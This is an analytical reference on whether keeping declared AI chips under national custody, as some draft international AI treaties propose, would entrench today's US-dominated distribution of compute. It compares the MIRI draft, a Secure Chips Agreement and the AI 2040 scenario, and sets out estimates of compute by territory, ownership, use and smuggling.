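# Whether national custody of declared AI compute would lock in today's distribution of chips

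## What national custody of declared AI compute means

Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several international agreements to restrict the development of advanced AI. Some of the drafts would gather the world's AI chips, the processors built for training and running AI models, into declared facilities. A declared facility is a data center that a state reports to the other parties and opens to their monitoring. National custody means that each declared facility stays under the physical and legal control of the state where it is located. *AI chips*, an overview by the research organization Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. The objection to national custody is that letting every state keep the chips on its territory would make the American lead permanent.

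No agreement of this kind is in force. The United States and China have so far agreed to much less. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the two presidents agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the two countries have no working channel for AI emergencies yet ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI). The objection therefore concerns drafts, and negotiators could still change the wording it depends on.

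### Chips, training runs and how to count them

AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series, perform many multiplications and additions in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a launch price of $34,000 for Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and a power draw of around 1,000 watts for a single AI chip at full load. An AI data center holds thousands of these chips, along with the power supply, the cooling and the fast cables that connect them.

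To train a model, chips repeatedly run it on a large body of data, measure its errors and adjust the numbers inside it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. An agreement can set its threshold in either one, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out, so readers of a draft need to check which it uses.

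Developers use thousands of chips because a large training run would take far too long on one. At its peak, an H100 does about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. If a developer gets half of that in practice, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy one chip for more than 3,000 years. Ten thousand chips would finish it in about four months if they work as one machine. Each chip computes its part of an adjustment to the model, and all of them have to exchange results before the next adjustment, which is why they need fast cables. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a think tank primer, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from better chips.

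Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. One copy needs far fewer chips than the training run did, and separate copies need to exchange little data, so an operator can spread them over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference to restrict training. Inspectors would allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips but limit the group's connection to the outside, so that text could pass but the much larger updates of a training run could not. Without such a restriction, the same chips can do both training and inference, and a state barred from large training runs could still use them for inference.

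To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The peak rates come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ. The unit also ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, which matter a good deal for inference. Capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year on an Epoch AI index that includes both, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute alone. Two states with the same H100e might therefore differ noticeably in what they can run.

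### Why verification proposals gather the chips

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes chips as the easiest AI input to control in a way that other states can check, because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset.

Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e. They base this threshold on an image classifier that found every data center above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled units like those at hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100e fit into a 12-meter container.

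That is one open-source test, as Koopmanschap and Barten concede, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the agencies may also face a harder job, since the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If a state conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e.

Small sites matter more because a large training run may not have to happen in one place. Scher and Thiergart worry that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Harack and colleagues assume, as a pessimistic starting point, that training across distant data centers will lose little efficiency.

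A state could in principle check on scattered chips remotely. Each chip would respond to signals from servers around the world, the delays would show roughly where it is, and a secret key inside the chip would prove that the responses came from it. But anyone who extracts the key can fake the location, and Scher and Thiergart judged that the method likely needs better protection against tampering than chips had in 2024. Human inspectors could start at once by visiting sites, counting the chips, installing cameras and checking that nothing leaves, but they can only do this at a manageable number of known sites. The drafts that consolidate chips would therefore move them from small sites into larger ones that inspectors can watch.

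This reasoning does not require *national* custody, because inspectors could count the same chips just as well in a neutral country or at a site under an international body. Leaving the chips where they are is cheaper, and governments would presumably resist handing them over, but those are separate arguments. Consolidation also does not require anyone to give up ownership, since a firm can keep using its chips remotely after they move.

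Verification does give another reason to keep compute concentrated, though. Scher and Thiergart remark that monitoring is easier when export controls keep compute in few countries, because fewer governments then have to take part. A proposal to spread chips more evenly would have to address the added difficulty of monitoring.

Consolidation is also proposed less often than one might expect from the debate. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Seven include some registry of where chips are, but only one, a 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, includes consolidation.

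### Five things that "control" can mean

An American firm might own a data center in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese firm. Control over the data center can mean territory, legal jurisdiction, ownership, right of use, or power over the supply of new chips, and no single state would have all five.

The case is invented, but it closely resembles real ones. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a site in Johor, in southern Malaysia, with an estimated 584,000 H100e and an unknown chip owner. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports a plan for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, to use a cluster worth around $2.5 billion that another firm, Aolani Cloud, formally owns and operates in Malaysia.

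Malaysia controls the **territory**. Its police can enter the building, its customs officers see what arrives, and as a last resort its government can cut the power or seize the chips. Short of that, it can ask questions. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) describes how the government looked into a story that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there. More recently, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

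**Legal jurisdiction** is much messier. Malaysian law applies because the building is in Malaysia, American law because the owner is American, and Chinese law because the tenant is Chinese. Since November 2026, the United States has also claimed authority over how foreign data centers use chips that fall under its export rules. The US Commerce Department's export-control office presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries (BIS 2026).

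According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data center anywhere in the world needs a US license if it uses covered chips to give a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s by The Vanguard USA's estimate. The requirement can apply to chips already installed if their use changes. BIS's power to impose it is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and that it had backed a bill to extend its authority.

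**Ownership** gives the American firm the right to sell the chips, choose its tenants and collect the rent. It also makes building in Malaysia easier. The November rule requires a license for advanced chips going there, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent, subject to reporting. The firm in the example could therefore bring chips into Malaysia without that license and still need a license to rent them to its Chinese tenant.

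The tenant has the **right of use**, so it can train a model in Malaysia and take the result home without owning any chips. Some accounts of national control leave this out. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, for example, covers only where compute is located and the nationalities of its owners and chip vendors. For several years, Chinese companies gained access to hardware they could not lawfully buy by renting it, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Right of use is a weak form of control. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold now have 90 days to obtain a license or face limits on future exports, and BIS maintains that its rules had prohibited the practice since 2023.

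**Control over the supply of new chips** belongs to none of the parties in the building. Nearly all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the specialized memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The United States influences this chain through export controls and partnerships. According to VOA's list, the nine partners that signed a supply-chain declaration with it in November 2026 include Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan or the Netherlands, so Washington depends in part on governments outside that group. China also gets chips despite the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there, and Huawei makes its own chips through a separate supply chain.

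National custody covers fairly little of this list. It confirms Malaysia's control of the building and the chips inside. It implies more legal control than it can provide without further terms, because the American license requirement would still bind the owner unless the United States agreed to waive it. Ownership, rental and supply stay as they were unless the agreement deals with them separately.

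### The claim in four steps

The argument that national custody would lock in the American lead needs four things to be true:

1. The present distribution of AI compute is very unequal.
2. National custody keeps it that way.
3. The inequality remains valuable under the agreement's limits on AI.
4. It lasts.

Any of them can fail, and the rest of the reference tests them in turn.

The inequality is the hardest point to deny, but its size depends on how control is defined. The Malaysian data center counts as Malaysian by territory, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Epoch AI's 72% figure is a count by territory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) announces a count by owning company instead, which would count the same data center as American.

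It is much less clear that custody would preserve today's distribution, because the rule determines who holds the chips at a given site, not where new chips go. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace continued, the chips in place today would provide less than half of the world's AI computing power within about a year. If an agreement also halted chip production, the halt would do more than custody to freeze the distribution. Custody could also weaken the United States' position, because host countries would gain firmer control over chips that American firms keep abroad.

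A lead in chips could also lose much of its value under a strict training limit, which caps the FLOP a developer may use to train one model. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At the lowest cap, 1,000 H100s running at half of peak speed, as before, could complete the largest lawful run in about twelve days. A state with a thousand times as many chips could not lawfully train a bigger model, but it could run far more inference and more experiments. It would also have a shorter breakout time, the time it would need to complete a forbidden run if it left the agreement.

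How long the lead would last depends on replacement chips. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Developers switch because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt. If an agreement stopped chip production, developers would have no newer chips to switch to, and today's chips would keep their rank until they broke down. If production continued, the Malaysian data center would need new chips within a few years to keep up, and custody of the building would not entitle Malaysia to buy them.

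## Reading a draft agreement for what it fixes

National custody would leave Malaysia in control of its data centers, but the agreement needs other clauses to settle whether Malaysia can buy new chips and whether a Chinese tenant can keep using the ones already there. A draft can easily omit some of those clauses.

Someone reading a draft can put six questions to it:

1. Who holds the existing chips?
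2. Who may receive new ones?
3. What happens when chips wear out?
4. Who may use them?
5. How long do the terms last?
6. Who can change them?

National custody settles only who holds existing chips. To freeze national shares, a draft agreement would also have to control new supply, either by stopping all production or by dividing new chips in proportion to what each state already has. Replacements for worn-out chips would have to follow the same proportions.

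Three proposals show how much the answers can vary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed, with a treaty text of fifteen articles and commentary. They want governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they describe many of the numbers in the text as guesses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but without treaty language. *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments make a deal called Plan A and delay superintelligence to 2040. The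 project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

### Who holds the existing chips

Article V of the MIRI draft obliges each member state to make sure that every cluster above 16 H100e within its jurisdiction is in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach few individuals, but three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would cross the line. (The draft bases its H100e on 16-bit operations and Epoch AI uses 8-bit ones, so the same chip can count for different amounts.)

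Large data centers could stay where they are, in private ownership, if inspectors can monitor and secure them. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues apply this to sites with more than 10,000 H100e. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move into a manageable number of larger facilities, but their owners could keep using them remotely. None of this moves chips across a border. To transfer chips, at home or abroad, a member would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the Coalition Technical Body, the staff that would run the agreement day to day.

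Each member must also submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register sets no quota, so a state may report more chips each time. It must list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available and connections to one another. It does not have to include the owner's nationality, so national shares calculated from it would be based on territory, and the American-owned data center in Malaysia would count as Malaysian.

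It is not entirely certain that custody would depend on where chips are located, because "jurisdiction" is not among the twenty terms Article II defines. The United States already claims authority over some uses of chips abroad, and it could argue that an American firm's chips in Malaysia are also within its jurisdiction. A negotiator who wants location to determine custody should probably replace "jurisdiction" with "territory".

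Custody under this draft is also conditional:

- If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off.
- After a violation, the Executive Council, which starts with the United States and China as its only members, can require a state to give up hardware.
- Verification may include mechanisms on the chips that let the Council disable them remotely.
- Article I reserves the right to own or operate potentially dangerous AI chips to member states. Malaysia would have no recognized claim to its data center if it stayed out.

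The commentary leaves oversight of large sites to "the relevant parties". A parallel version at If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, assigns that oversight jointly to the domestic government and an international agency. That wording is closer to national custody because it gives the domestic government its own role.

The Secure Chips Agreement has no comparable rule for existing chips. Belfield proposes a registry that tracks advanced chips from factory to data center to destruction. It could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Nobody would have to move chips or hand them over. Belfield uses the phrase "chain of custody" to mean a record of which company is responsible if a chip goes missing.

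Plan A also relies on tracking. Buteau writes in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments and auditors follow major chip flows and large data centers. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, describes reciprocal inspections and a reorganization of American compute infrastructure. Tracking and inspection are compatible with almost any custody rule, so the scenario and its supplements need to be checked for where the sites are and who controls them.

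### Who may receive new chips

The MIRI draft deals with new chips in Article VI, separately from custody. Production may continue wherever inspectors can monitor it, and inspectors track each new chip until it is installed in a declared facility. The draft sets no national quotas. It presumes approval for sales within and between member states and denial for sales to anyone else, so new chips go to whichever members can find a seller and pay.

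Scher and colleagues also write that governments could ban the production of new AI chips altogether if monitoring factories proved infeasible. National shares would then hardly move, apart from breakdowns and transfers of existing chips, whereas under Article VI as it stands they could move a good deal in either direction. Article V, the custody clause, could stay the same in both cases, so it cannot be what produces the freeze.

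The presumption of approval governs how the Technical Body treats a proposed sale, but it does not oblige anyone to sell. The United States could join and keep its own export controls on China, because nothing in Article VI requires a member to license exports. A Chinese negotiator who wanted the agreement to open the American chip market would need to ask for another clause.

Article III adds a further complication by giving each member of the Executive Council a veto over decisions of the Technical Body. Read literally, this would let Washington and Beijing block shipments to each other's buyers, or to those of any other member, even after the Technical Body had approved them. The presumption of approval would not prevent this. It is unclear whether the veto should apply to individual shipments.

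The rule for chipmaking equipment is stricter. Any transfer, even within or between member states, needs the consensus of the Executive Council. China would have to consent before a Dutch lithography machine could go to a factory in Arizona, and the United States would have to consent before one could go to a factory in Shanghai. Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can supply chips for many more, and that a state might join, build up an industry and then withdraw.

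This may matter more than custody for the distribution of compute. Existing chips lose importance as new ones arrive, but a country that cannot expand its factories stays dependent on foreign sellers. China has its own chip industry but still needs foreign equipment for the most advanced production. The MIRI draft would turn a restriction that the United States and its allies now maintain into a treaty rule, though it would also give China the same power over American factories.

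Article VIII adds to the effect by restricting research into better ways of making AI chips and into faster or more efficient designs. The commentary treats the design research as banned. The article does not distinguish between a world first and a company catching up with what a competitor already does. If developing a Huawei chip as good as Nvidia's current one would count as restricted research, today's gap in chip quality might last as long as the agreement, even without the custody clause.

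Two other provisions look neutral but could affect states unequally. One requires production to halt at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor, which would hurt a state more if it had a secretive domestic industry it did not want to open. The other is the presumption of denial, which could apply to the machines Taiwan's factories need. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, but it might not be able to join as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they suggest something similar for chips. That arrangement would have to treat Taiwan as a member for trade to exempt those machines from the presumption of denial.

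The Executive Council may also limit total annual production. The limit should leave room for replacing aging chips and for "modest expansion", but the draft does not divide the total among states. Without national shares, a tight limit would leave buyers competing for a small supply, and the richest would probably get most of it. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They may mean the lead in AI models, since a ceiling on training would hold every developer to the same maximum size of training run. The United States could lose that lead and still keep its lead in chips.

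The Secure Chips Agreement is almost entirely about new chips. Participating states would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that comply with the safeguards of a proposed International AI Agency. A compliant state could buy as many as it liked. A state that did not comply would lose access but could regain it by complying later.

Here the distribution depends mostly on who can qualify. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. In that case Chinese buyers would remain cut off and the gap could widen. But Belfield also defends the agreement as a way to loosen export controls, since a state could earn access by showing that it complies. If China were eligible and showed this, it could buy the same chips as everyone else. The wording on exports could be identical in both cases, so a reader also has to check the agency's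 membership rules. Belfield expects some resentment even outside China, for example from the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI when he wrote.

Under Plan A, the total stock of compute apparently keeps growing, though the evidence for this is two comments below AI Futures Project's announcement, not the terms of the deal. One reader describes a plan in which most AI progress comes from more compute, while governments deliberately slow algorithmic improvements. A contributor from Lightcone, whose staff worked on the scenario for months, prefers a variant that would restrict the supply of compute "instead of building tons of datacenters".

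If the stock grows a lot, the rule for dividing the growth will matter more than the rule for existing chips. The relevant provisions in the full scenario are therefore any national shares and the conditions under which a state may add capacity. The plan's general aim, as Buteau summarizes it, is that no single lab or nation should have exclusive control over superintelligent systems. That aim does not settle how chips would be divided, because China could have enough chips to prevent exclusive American control and still have far fewer than the United States.

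### What happens when chips wear out

The MIRI draft's rules on worn-out chips are meant to stop anyone from secretly repairing and reusing them, but they don't give the holder a right to new ones. Nobody may salvage or resell parts from broken or surplus chips without permission, and these chips count as functional until the Technical Body has certified their destruction. A count based on the register could therefore overstate the number of working chips, particularly in a state with an old stock.

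A state that scraps 10,000 chips is not entitled to 10,000 replacements. It has to buy them under the rules for new chips, with the same presumption of approval and the same risk of a veto. The provision on annual limits lists replacement as a purpose, but it applies to world production and guarantees nothing to any one country.

A clause that let each state replace its own chips one for one and add no others would turn the first register into a permanent quota and lock in the American lead about as directly as a treaty could. None of the MIRI articles does this, but anyone negotiating from the draft should watch for such a clause, because it could be presented as a technical detail about maintenance.

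Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement also depends on chips improving rapidly. He argues that a state cannot simply stockpile advanced chips because they fall behind within months or years, so losing access to new generations soon makes it uncompetitive. The MIRI draft would slow or stop that improvement by limiting chip research. Old chips would then keep their relative value for longer, and losing access to new ones would hurt a state mainly when its existing chips failed. Combining Belfield's export rule with MIRI's research limits would therefore weaken the incentive that the export rule depends on and favor states that start out with many chips.

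Plan A's announcement contains no terms, so it has no replacement rule. In the scenario, a reader needs to check whether replacing old chips counts towards any limit on growth. If it does not, a state with many old chips could increase its capacity considerably just by replacing them with better ones.

### Who may use the chips

Under the MIRI draft, owners can keep using their chips for permitted activities, such as running existing models. They must accept continuous on-site verification, which can include cameras, inspectors, and limits on the connections between chips. The draft prohibits the largest training runs. For medium-sized ones, American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the facility and give written approval. A French university would need the consent of both to do such a run on French chips in France.

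American and Chinese inspectors could each refuse a medium-sized training run in the other's country. Both countries would control the chips on their own territory, but neither could decide alone what to train on them. This limits the value of custody, although it leaves the ordinary running of models largely unaffected. At sensitive facilities, foreign inspectors may get less physical access and depend more on automated methods. States with many military or intelligence data centers would benefit most from that exception.

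The draft does not guarantee states with few chips access to anyone else's. Scher and colleagues suggest access to AI infrastructure as an incentive for joining, but only in the commentary, not in an article. The draft does not stop people in non-member states from renting chips in member states, as long as the work is monitored. The commentary mentions a ban on such rentals as a possible further step. The agreement would therefore allow the Chinese tenant in Malaysia to stay, but the tenant would still need any license that American law requires.

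The Secure Chips Agreement could separate the use of chips even further from their possession. Belfield suggests several on-chip features, including multiparty control, where the chips for a frontier training run start only after all parties have approved the work cryptographically. That would give each party a veto over training on hardware it does not own. Multiparty control is an option for a later phase, after several years of development, and an agreement under this name might not include it.

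Plan A's conditions on use include what a critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, calls "radical transparency", meaning that people outside AI companies could understand how the companies train their systems. This would spread knowledge about training, but it would not give a state with few chips the right to run anything on someone else's chips.

### How long the terms last and who can change them

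The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might have to last decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, but they do not specify the exact conditions for lifting it. A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that time, it must either make all its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment permanently inoperable or move them out of its territory, into control that the Executive Council approves.

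On paper, a state holds its chips only while it is a member, so the United States could not leave and keep its stock. It is hard to see who would enforce this against the United States, even though the draft permits sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against dangerous AI projects. The withdrawal article also does not address whether a departing Council member keeps its vote during the notice period. A member that kept its vote could reject every arrangement for its own chips except the one it prefers.

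Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centers to shut them down permanently, or new chips could require regular approval from several states to keep working. Governments could also move key infrastructure to third countries. Each safeguard would reduce the control that national custody gives a state, and moving the infrastructure would end national custody for the sites concerned.

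Amendments need only the consensus of the Executive Council. Other members can make recommendations, which the Council must consider but may reject. The head of the Technical Body can make urgent changes for 30 days, but only to training thresholds, the size of covered clusters and the limits on research. Neither Malaysia nor a majority of all members could outvote the Council on the allocation of chips unless the Council first admitted more states and changed its rules.

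A proposed change fails if the United States and China disagree, so China could not impose national quotas and the United States could not impose a production limit to protect its lead. Since production and trade in chips may continue by default, a deadlock would let the stock keep growing unless one side vetoed shipments. Transfers of chipmaking equipment are barred by default, so a deadlock would stop them. For every important clause, a reader should check what happens if the parties cannot agree.

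Belfield sets no duration or amendment procedure for the Secure Chips Agreement. He does say it needs the participation of the countries that dominate the supply chain (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea). Those countries could start it among themselves, and they could presumably also tighten or relax the export rule even if importing states objected. The proposed agency would help write the safeguards and check compliance, so its voting rules would matter nearly as much as the agreement's.

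Friedman describes Plan A as a decade-long international regime. A commenter on the announcement understands AI Futures Project to expect that the treaty will eventually fall apart and the arms race resume. If that is right, each country's stock of chips when the deal ends would matter greatly, and a state might want to build up its stock while the deal still holds. On changing the terms, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal has no actual decision procedures. A growing stock makes the objection more serious, because someone has to decide repeatedly where the new capacity goes.

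The table compares the three proposals. "Check scenario" marks points where Plan A's announcement gives no terms, so readers need to consult the full scenario and its supplements.

| Question | MIRI draft | Secure Chips Agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds existing chips? | Owners keep them in declared facilities; large sites stay in place | Current holders; a registry tracks the chips | Auditors track large data centers; for site location and control, check scenario |
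| Who may receive new ones? | Member states that can buy them; no national quotas; possible limit on world production | States that comply with the agency's safeguards; no quotas | Commenters describe a growing stock; for national shares and growth rules, check scenario |
| What happens when chips wear out? | Supervised destruction; no right to replacements | Registry records destruction; replacements depend on continued compliance | Check scenario |
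| Who may use them? | Owners and remote users, for permitted work; medium-sized training needs American and Chinese approval | Users who follow the safeguards; joint approval of large training runs is an option | Developers who disclose how they train; for access by other states, check scenario |
| How long do the terms last? | No end date; a state that withdraws must give up its covered chips | No term set; a state can lose and regain access | About a decade, by one critic's description |
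| Who can change them? | The United States and China by consensus, plus any states they admit to the Council | No procedure set; supplier states have the most leverage | No actual decision procedures, according to a critic |

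## Counting AI compute by territory, owner and user

The MIRI draft would require each state to register the chips in its jurisdiction, which most likely means those on its territory. Many published figures on American and Chinese compute count something else, such as the chips each country's companies own or can use. China's share is about 10% by territory. Its share by ownership is 5 or 6% without smuggled chips and about 9% with them. Its share by use is probably between 10 and 14%, because Chinese companies rent a lot of compute abroad. The American share is above 70% by both territory and ownership.

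### Territory

The broadest count by territory relies on customs records. Epoch AI's page *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that combines import records with data on domestic production. The first results, from October 2026, are the 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, which includes chips that China makes itself. The data cover 2022 to June 2026, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*.

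Customs records usually give a category of goods, a value and a country of origin, so analysts have to estimate how much of the value was AI hardware and how much compute the money bought. A server may also cross several borders between the chip factory and the data center, and counting it at each one inflates the total. Cumulative import figures also include chips that have since failed, and may include others still waiting for a building with enough power.

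Smuggling causes a further error, because the exporting and importing countries can record different amounts for the same trade. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An analyst who relied on the Malaysian records would assign to Malaysia $3.2 billion of servers that had already arrived in China. At the prices in the largest American smuggling case, that is about 180,000 H100e, or less than 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The error could be larger, since smugglers can use other routes. If a customs count missed every chip in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, it would understate China's share at the end of 2025 by about three percentage points.

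Errors of this size would not change the ranking. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also estimates that roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, though its estimate may rely partly on the same data.

Converting shares into quantities of compute requires a world total, which goes out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a January total of 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). By April, Epoch AI's total was 20 million. The stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If it kept growing at that pace, it reached about 45 million H100e in the autumn. This extrapolation is good enough for rough shares.

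About 18% of the compute supplied since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China, a group that includes all of Europe, the Gulf states, Japan, India and Southeast Asia. A Hindi explainer by the Indian news outlet ABP Live puts India's share of world compute at 1.6% but does not make the source of that figure clear. If it is right, India has around 700,000 H100e. Data centers in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about that much in the first ten months of 2026, counting only sites whose tenants are probably Chinese. A country's share can therefore depend heavily on a few buildings, particularly if that share is small.

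*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older survey of individual clusters, reports 75% for the United States and 15% for China. These are shares of the computing power in its sample of the world's clusters. Even Epoch AI's newer catalog of large data centers covers only a minority of the estimated world stock.

The 15% and 10% figures do not show that China's share fell. The 15% comes from a sample, so it depends on which data centers the researchers missed. Chinese sites are probably harder to find, and when the Federal Reserve (2026) charted Epoch AI's cluster data, it labeled the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they included only verified systems. But nobody knows whether the survey missed proportionally more compute in China than in the United States, so the 15% could be too high or too low.

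### Ownership

To count compute by owner, Epoch AI starts with chip vendors' sales and uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports to assign the chips to buyers. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. The full American share must be higher, since SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave also own large numbers of chips.

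Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips. This is consistent with Epoch AI's work on smuggling, which puts publicly alleged cases at almost 300,000 H100e, or about a quarter of the compute that China had bought legally or produced. That implies a legal stock of 1.1 to 1.2 million H100e, or 5 to 6% of a world total of 20 to 22 million.

The 71% by ownership and the 72% by territory count different sets of chips. American cloud companies often build data centers in other countries, and foreign companies can own chips in the United States. The territorial figure also covers an extra half year, during which the United States received an unusually high share of new chips. At the end of 2025, the American share by territory was therefore probably a few points below 72%, while the share by ownership was at least 71% and likely more. This implies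 that American companies held more compute abroad than foreign companies held in the United States, although the size of the difference is uncertain.

Epoch AI does not apply a strict legal test of ownership, and outside investors or a data center developer may own part of what it assigns to a technology company. It counts rented chips as the property of the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their compute, hardly appear. The "China" category covers companies based in China, whether or not the government has a stake in them. A treaty that allocated chips by ownership would need much firmer definitions, especially for joint ventures between companies from different countries.

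### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e for the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One of the estimate's two parts starts with chips that went missing outside China. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100e, were diverted. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of this, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. The detection rate is largely a guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This gives a median estimate of about 530,000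 H100e.

The other half starts with the gray market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adds an amount for buyers who don't use middlemen. It assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and, for most periods, that each sells about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e.

The two halves roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both ranges are so wide that they would probably overlap even if one were badly wrong. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, had earlier estimated 452,000 H100e. The two estimates are closer in number of chips, at 378,000 for ChinaTalk and 466,000 for Epoch AI. Much of the remaining difference arises because Epoch AI assumes people smuggled more of the newest Nvidia models in 2025.

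Adding the median estimate of smuggled compute raises China's share of the world's compute by ownership at the end of 2025 from 5–6% to about 9%. The full range is roughly 7–14%. At the upper end, most of the compute in China would be smuggled.

### Use

Compute is hardest to count by user because most rental contracts are private. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a count of how much compute the leading AI developers use, regardless of who owns it. The count is organized by developer, so it does not give national totals. ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress have tried to estimate China's total directly.

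ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimates that China had access to 2.8 million H100e through all channels, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That was about 14% of the world total at the time. About 460,000 H100e came from legal purchases from foreign companies, about 450,000 from smuggled chips, and around 1 million from foreign data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. This leaves a little under 1 million for chips made in China, although the medians of separate estimates do not add up exactly.

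ChinaTalk's companion article under the same title tries to check the number from the demand side. It estimates that AI services in China need 237,000 H100e running continuously. Deployed inference chips are busy about 55% of the time, so China needs some 431,000 H100e for inference, plus 128,000 for training. The article assumes that only 20% of all Chinese AI chips are working at a given moment, since the others are in reserve, in transit or between jobs. Dividing the total for inference and training by 20% gives 2.8 million, the same as the supply-side count.

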